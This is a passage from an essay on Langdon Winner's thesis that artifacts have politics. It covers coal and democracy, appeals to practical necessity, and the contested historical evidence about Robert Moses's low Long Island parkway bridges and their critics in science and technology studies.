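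A 2026 essay from 4TU.Ethics and Technology extends this doubt to coal. It begins with *Carbon Democracy* (2011), in which Timothy Mitchell argues that coal helped to create mass democracy. Industrial economies depended so heavily on coal that miners, railway workers and dockers could bring a country to a halt, and they used this power to win voting rights, legal unions and welfare. Oil later weakened their position. The essay then compares Mitchell's argument with Victor Seow's *Carbon Technocracy* (2022), a study of the Chinese coal city of Fushun. Japanese colonial rulers, Chinese Nationalists and Chinese Communists controlled Fushun at different times, and all of them used its coal for much the same programme of state-led heavy industry. So coal gave workers an opportunity in some countries, but it did not necessarily lead to democracy.

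China now has fast-growing solar, battery and electric car industries under one-party rule, and 4TU takes this as a further warning against assuming that renewable energy will make societies more democratic. The warning is fair, but it does not fully answer the advocates of 1980. They were thinking more about who would run the panels than who would make them, and a village can control its own electricity with panels from a Chinese factory.

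### Practical necessity as an argument

Winner says that in a world of human-made systems "nothing is 'required' in an absolute sense". People could always shut a plant or accept slower trains. He is concerned with how people argue once they depend on a running system. If someone proposes that workers share in the management of a factory, for example, the reply is, "Fine, but that's no way to run a railroad". This may be true, but it answers a claim about what workers are owed with a claim about smooth operation. Winner thinks that in societies built on large technical systems, practical reasons tend to win almost automatically, and anyone who insists on moral ones sounds unrealistic.

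Longo and Coeckelbergh point out that researchers can observe both the internal and external conditions Winner describes. This is why evidence from carriers and from France is relevant. But Winner is also right that the question is not solely empirical. Observers can report what a factory loses by being run democratically, but people still have to decide whether the loss is too great.

A reader can also ask who benefits from a claim of necessity. Marx collected examples from the history of the Factory Acts, the British laws that limited working hours. Pottery manufacturers had protested that the nature of their work made such limits impossible. Parliament brought them under the law in 1864, and within sixteen months they had new drying stoves and a better way of preparing the clay, and were producing more than before. Match manufacturers had thought it essential that boys keep dipping matches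 in melted phosphorus while they ate their dinner, with the poisonous vapour rising into their faces. The law led to a dipping machine that kept the vapour away from them. In both trades, the practice was necessary only for the method the owners already used. But Parliament could not have removed the need to guard an atom bomb by passing a law, so each claim of necessity has to be examined separately.

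Winner also worries that such reasoning will spread from companies to government. He cites a study of American business leaders who doubted that one person, one vote could work for a country when it did not work for a firm, though he admits that the study's findings are far from conclusive. He sees the same attitude in President Carter's proposal for an Energy Mobilization Board to speed up important energy projects. Congress rejected the board later in 1980, so appeals to necessity do not always succeed.

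Contributors to the 2026 volume *Arrangements of Power* disagree about how far AI fits the second sense. Keymolen and van der Haak (2026), in *Artificial Intentions*, argue that AI in government is inherently political because its need for data, expertise and infrastructure calls for a more horizontal form of governance and attracts partnerships with private companies, which may gain power over public business. The partnerships seem to fit Winner's weaker version, strong compatibility, because a government could in principle build more of its own systems. Damien Williams (2026), in *On Bullshit Engines' Politics*, agrees that AI has politics but traces them to the values that people build into it, often through biased training data. He denies that AI or its present forms are inevitable, and thinks that talk of inevitability helps the companies that make AI. One of his examples resembles Marx's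 potters. AI companies said that they could not feasibly mark their systems' output so that others could recognise it, but OpenAI turned out to have a tool that could identify its own text with 99.9 per cent accuracy, as long as nobody had heavily edited it.

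## Robert Moses's bridges and the dispute over where power lies

The low bridges, Winner's best-known example, take up only three paragraphs of his essay. Robert Moses built roads, parks and bridges around New York from the 1920s to the 1970s. Winner says that about 200 overpasses on Moses's Long Island parkways are unusually low, some only nine feet above the kerb. Buses, which were twelve feet tall, could not pass under them. White people with cars could drive to Jones Beach, Moses's much-praised seaside park, but poor and Black New Yorkers, who normally used public transport, could not take the same roads. According to Winner, Moses intended this out of class bias and racial prejudice, and "made doubly sure" of it by vetoing a railway extension to the beach.

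Winner found the story in *The Power Broker* (1974), Robert Caro's biography of Moses. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), the German sociologist Bernward Joerges traced Caro's account to two interviews, with Sidney Shapiro and Lee Koppelman. Shapiro, an engineer who had worked closely with Moses, said that Moses told him to build the bridges too low for buses. Koppelman, a regional planner on Long Island, had noticed a low bridge while driving and bought a yardstick to measure the next one. He told Caro that he "knew right then what the old son of a gun had done" when he found that it was eleven feet high at the kerb.

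Only Shapiro's interviews are evidence of what Moses wanted, since Koppelman inferred the motive from the bridges' height. Shapiro gave Caro 100 hours of interviews on condition that Caro use nothing while Shapiro was alive, according to Kessler's (2021) Washington Post fact check, *Robert Moses and the saga of the racist parkway bridges*. Shapiro died in 1972. The condition is a reason to think he spoke frankly, but it also meant nobody could question him once the book was out.

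The story combines three claims: that the bridges were unusually low, that Moses had them built low to exclude people, and that they did exclude people. The evidence is much better for some than for others.

### How low the bridges were

Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, had long doubted the story, he writes in *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* (2017). To test it, he recorded the clearances of the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway, which leads towards Jones Beach. He compared them with 20 on other parkways of roughly the same period, including the Saw Mill and the Hutchinson River in Westchester County, north of the city. The Southern State bridges were substantially lower, and he concluded that Shapiro had been right. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives his average for the eastbound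 Southern State as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, with four bridges below eight feet. The highest average he cited was 123.2 inches, on the Saw Mill.

The Westchester parkways make a good comparison because they set the pattern that Moses's designers followed. But Campanella measured only one of Moses's roads, so his figures do not establish the height of all 200 or so overpasses. He also measured it about ninety years after it was built, and resurfacing can reduce the clearance under a bridge, although it would have done so in Westchester too.

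Peter Shulman, the historian whose doubts prompted the Post's fact check, questioned whether the difference mattered in practice. He told Kessler that an average bus today is about 118 inches tall and that the safe clearance on the Saw Mill must be less than that. If so, a bus of that height could not have used either road. Nor could a bus of twelve feet, the height Winner gave, which is well above both averages. The extra 15 inches or so would have mattered only for buses between about nine and ten feet tall, and nobody in this dispute has produced reliable heights for the buses of the 1920s.

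So Moses's bridges were low even for a parkway, at least on the Southern State. They are low enough to stop some modern vehicles. Ein Habar (2023), in *Path Dependence*, cites reports that a coach full of students hit one of the overpasses in April 2018, injuring dozens.

### Why Moses built them low

Joerges's main objection is that buses were banned from parkways anyway. The ban also covered lorries and other commercial vehicles, and it long predated Moses. Timothy Davis, who studied American scenic roads, told Joerges that nineteenth-century parkways were long parks with a drive through them, meant for light carriages. They excluded heavy wagons and rarely admitted horse-drawn omnibuses. American engineers told Joerges that raising the bridges would have cost a great deal and served no purpose, because tall vehicles were not allowed on the road. The Columbia historian Kenneth Jackson,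 who told Kessler that "Caro is wrong", says that Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of the bridge designs, also put their height down to cost.

The ban explains why Moses could build low bridges, but not why his were lower than those in Westchester, where the same ban applied. Cost might explain the difference, if Moses was more eager to save money or the ground was different. Joerges also points out that Moses took care to fit each bridge to its surroundings, but this would better explain why the heights varied than why they were lower on average.

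Shapiro had an answer to the point about the ban. In a 2016 interview excerpted in *Robert Moses Is A Racist Whatever*, Caro recalled him saying that Moses's side had got a law passed against buses, but that a later law could undo it, whereas a bridge is very hard to remove once built. Joerges unintentionally supports this reasoning when he mentions that one parkway of the period, the road from Washington to George Washington's home at Mount Vernon, did admit buses, after the bus companies won the right in a long argument. A parks commissioner who wanted to keep buses out for good therefore had a reason not to rely on a legal ban alone.

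But wanting to keep buses out does not necessarily mean wanting to keep Black people out. In the passage Joerges quotes, Caro introduces the bridges as one of several ways of restricting "poor and lower-middle-class families". He then says there were "further measures" for Black visitors. Bus groups needed permits, which Black groups found very hard to get for Jones Beach, and Moses had the pool there kept icy because he believed Black people disliked cold water. Caro's sources for the permits and the pool were two city officials, not Shapiro. On this reading, the bridges were aimed mainly at poorer people, and the measures aimed specifically at Black people were administrative. By 2016 Caro was saying that the bridges were meant to keep out poor people, "particularly poor people of color".

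There is little doubt that Moses was prejudiced. Campanella cites monkey-themed decorations in a Harlem playground and a remark about "scum floating up from Puerto Rico", though he adds that Moses also gave Harlem one of the best public swimming pools of the 1930s. Joerges calls Moses a "structural racist" who never pursued explicitly racist schemes, which is hard to reconcile with Caro's account of the permits and the pool, if his sources were right. The railway veto also fits Shapiro's story, but Moses may have had another motive, since he believed that the railway and the development it brought were ruining Long Island.

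All this makes it believable that Moses gave the order. But the only direct evidence is still one man's recollection some forty years later, and Joerges could find no older source.

### Whether the bridges kept people away

People without cars could reach Jones Beach, contrary to the impression many retellings leave. Joerges notes that a railway had linked Manhattan and Long Island since 1877 and that a fairly dense network of ordinary roads ran alongside and across the parkways. Kessler links to a 1937 schedule for buses to Jones Beach and to a state publicity photograph of buses parked in front of the beach's water tower.

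Caro wrote that buses had to use local roads to reach the beach, which made the trip discouragingly long. Winner is less careful, but he too says only that the bridges helped to "limit access" to the beach. On Jenny Davis's scale, the bridges refused the bus and discouraged its passengers. The 1937 schedule is consistent with that.

It is much harder to say how many people the slower journey put off. In 1967 Caro and his wife stood at the entrance to the Jones Beach car park counting visitors by race, and found very few Black people. But many of these visitors had presumably come by car, and a bridge that stops buses can't explain why so few Black drivers came. Correspondents told Joerges that few poor Black people went there even in the 1990s, though he admits this may be only an impression. The permits and the treatment of Black visitors could account for much of the pattern, and so could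 the cost of getting there. In a 1951 report that Joerges quotes, Moses complained that low-income families were going to overcrowded Coney Island instead because of an 80-cent one-way fare.

Winner also exaggerates how neatly the roads divided people by income. Timothy Davis pointed out that by the 1920s many working-class Americans could afford a cheap or second-hand car. The bridges probably made the beach harder to reach for people without cars, but nobody has measured the effect.

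### The story at the White House

In April 2021 the fact-checking site PolitiFact presented the bridge story as established history in an article on racism in highway planning. On 8 November the US transportation secretary, Pete Buttigieg, raised it at the White House. He said that if planners built a highway to divide a white and a Black neighbourhood, or an underpass too low for a bus carrying "mostly Black and Puerto Rican kids" to a beach, this reflected racism in the design. Conservatives on Twitter mocked him. The New-York Historical Society, which then had an exhibition on Caro's research, backed the story.

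Kessler's first instinct was to defend Buttigieg too, until Shulman told him that historians had largely debunked the anecdote. After hearing from both sides, Kessler decided that the question "cannot be easily resolved" and advised Buttigieg to keep to what was "historically unimpeachable". His conclusion seems about right for Moses's motive, but less so for the height of the bridges, because Campanella's measurements are fairly good evidence on that point.

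Kessler also noted that hardly anyone disputes the first half of Buttigieg's remark, about highways and neighbourhoods. The bridges had drawn attention away from a much better-documented form of discrimination. History News Network's *Robert Moses is Dead* argues that Moses was unusual in his power but not in his racism, since planners and the federal government took much the same approach across the country. Joerges had suspected in 1999 that blaming Moses relieved other planners and social scientists of guilt about a culture they belonged to.

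### Where Winner's critics locate the power

STS scholars also disagree about whether the power the story describes lies in the bridges, a question that would remain even if every detail of the story were true.

The French sociologist Bruno Latour holds that a thing has power only through its links with other things and people. Joerges illustrates this with Latour's 1988 article on automatic door closers, which make doors hard to manage for small children, the very old and anyone carrying packages. A millionaire with full hands would have the same trouble as a removal man. Similarly, a low bridge keeps someone from a beach only in combination with a tall bus, a passenger who has no car and a railway that stops short of the sea. In *On Technical Mediation* (1994), Latour presented his approach as a way to stop treating humans and non-humans as separate worlds.

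In *Which politics for which artifacts?*, an editorial for the design magazine *Domus*, Latour (2004) accepted that Moses meant to keep lorries off the parkways, but called the racial reading "pure ideology". He did not mention Shapiro's testimony. His better argument is that designers have little control over the later effects of their work. The nineteenth-century architects of his own Paris building put in a steep back staircase so that servants would not meet the owners. The servants have gone, and students who rent the top-floor rooms now climb six storeys while the owners take the lift, though nobody planned to inconvenience students.

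This is a good warning against inferring a designer's motive from a design, as Koppelman did with his yardstick. It is a weaker objection to Winner's general view, because he thought designs could be political without anyone intending it. The staircase even fits his argument quite well, since an old decision about who deserves comfort still affects people who had no part in it, and reversing it would require tearing the building down.

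Steve Woolgar, a British sociologist, made a more basic objection in 1991: stories like Winner's depend on a definite account of what a technology did, which people often dispute. Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, made the same argument against Joerges, who in their view had only replaced one account of Moses's intentions with another. They called the bridge story an urban legend that would keep spreading whatever anyone found out. They also printed a bus timetable. According to Berry (2015), writing on a mailing list for historians of computing, they had discussed publishing it alone as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". Joerges described the timetable as invented, so the 1937 schedule is better evidence.

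Woolgar is right that Winner treats the effects of the bridges as settled when they are not. But people can settle some questions by measurement, such as whether a particular bus fits under a particular bridge, even if they can argue indefinitely about what Moses intended.

Joerges compares built things to words. A judge's sentence sends someone to prison because the judge has an authority that a passer-by saying the same words would lack. Joerges thinks that bridges and roads similarly represent rights of ownership and access, which people grant, contest and change. In his view, a structure has definite effects only through the people authorised to speak for it, and physical form by itself constrains people "only rarely and in the most trivial senses".

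The parkways partly fit this view, since the legal ban was enough to keep law-abiding bus companies away. But the coach in 2018 was on the road illegally, and the bridge stopped it. If New York repealed the ban, tall coaches still could not use the Southern State until somebody rebuilt the overpasses. The bridges' power is limited, but it doesn't depend on anyone's authority, and Shapiro said this was the kind of power Moses wanted.

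Joerges later denied that he had set out to prove Winner wrong about the facts. In *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), his reply to Woolgar and Cooper, he said that his own version could also be told differently and that he had deliberately chosen sources favourable to Moses. He had wanted to show that social scientists should be careful with parables, and that Winner's theory was doubtful for any artifact. Readers could easily miss this aim, because his original article has a section headed "How It Really Was" and its abstract calls Winner's story "counterfactual".

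He also rejected the label "urban legend" because such legends have no known author or supporting documents, and this story has both. He expected fewer people to repeat it. Woolgar and Cooper predicted the opposite, and Buttigieg's remarks suggest they were right.

### Winner's reply to the constructivists

Winner had answered this kind of criticism in "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty" (1993), before Joerges wrote. The paper criticizes social constructivism, the view that what a technology is and does depends on how social groups interpret and negotiate it. Constructivists typically identify the groups with an interest in a new device, show that each understood it differently, and follow the process until one version wins. Winner thought this approach was useful but stopped too early. In a passage quoted in the same mailing-list discussion as Berry's, he complains that "the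 consequences of prevailing are seldom a focus of study".

Winner also asked who counts as a relevant group. A historian who followed the negotiations over the Southern State Parkway would meet engineers, landowners and park officials. Winner's story is about the people who might have gone to the beach by bus, but they would hardly appear, because nobody consulted them. He also complained that constructivists paid little attention to the deeper structures of power in a society, and that by treating every interpretation as open they avoided saying whether a technology was good or bad.

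Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, mostly agree with Winner about power. They write that the original approach left differences in power between groups "largely invisible", and that its founders came to accept much of this criticism. The charge of moral indifference is more doubtful. *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* argues that Winner misunderstood what constructivists mean by relativism and how judgement relates to action. A sociologist can describe a dispute about pesticides without taking sides and still have a view about who should win.

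Winner's reply also leaves Woolgar's question about evidence unanswered. Anyone who criticises a design's consequences has to establish what they were. When Joerges interviewed him in 1994, Winner said of the Moses article, "My point is not explanatory, it is about political choices." But the political choice depends on the explanation: the state has a reason to raise the bridges if they kept poor people from the beach, but if the permits and fares did, raising the bridges would cost a lot and achieve very little.

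### What the essay loses without the bridges

If Shapiro was mistaken or Caro misunderstood him, Winner loses his best example of someone deliberately building a social aim into a lasting design. Joerges considers it the only immediately plausible case of this kind in the essay. McCormick had a deliberate aim in using his moulding machines, but he bought them rather than designing them. Rosenberger's benches with armrests would be a safer example, because anyone can see that the armrests stop people from lying down.

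In *The Public Thing* (2009), Mark Coeckelbergh accepts that Joerges had shown the story to be counterfactual, but says that it still illustrates how artifacts can have political consequences, whether or not anyone intends them. A false story can explain what such a consequence would look like, but evidence that any exist has to come from cases like the tomato harvester and the buses that wheelchair users could not board, neither of which depends on the Moses story.

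The bridges have no bearing on Winner's argument about inherently political technologies. In the 2015 mailing-list discussion, the historian James Sumner thought the argument about nuclear power and policing was a stronger answer to the title question than the bridges. He wrote that his students always ended up discussing the bridges anyway, and he suspected this was because "there are racist bridges" sounds so odd that people want to take a position on it.

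Joerges's account of the parkways may give Winner a better example than the one it discredits. If parkways throughout the United States excluded buses, then public authorities were building roads to parks and beaches that only people with cars could use. They inherited the rule from carriage drives and kept it to protect the scenery, and most of them probably gave little thought to people without cars. The parkway would then be like the tomato harvester, a case where harm doesn't depend on anyone having intended it. The bus ban would also affect far more people than the Long Island overpasses.
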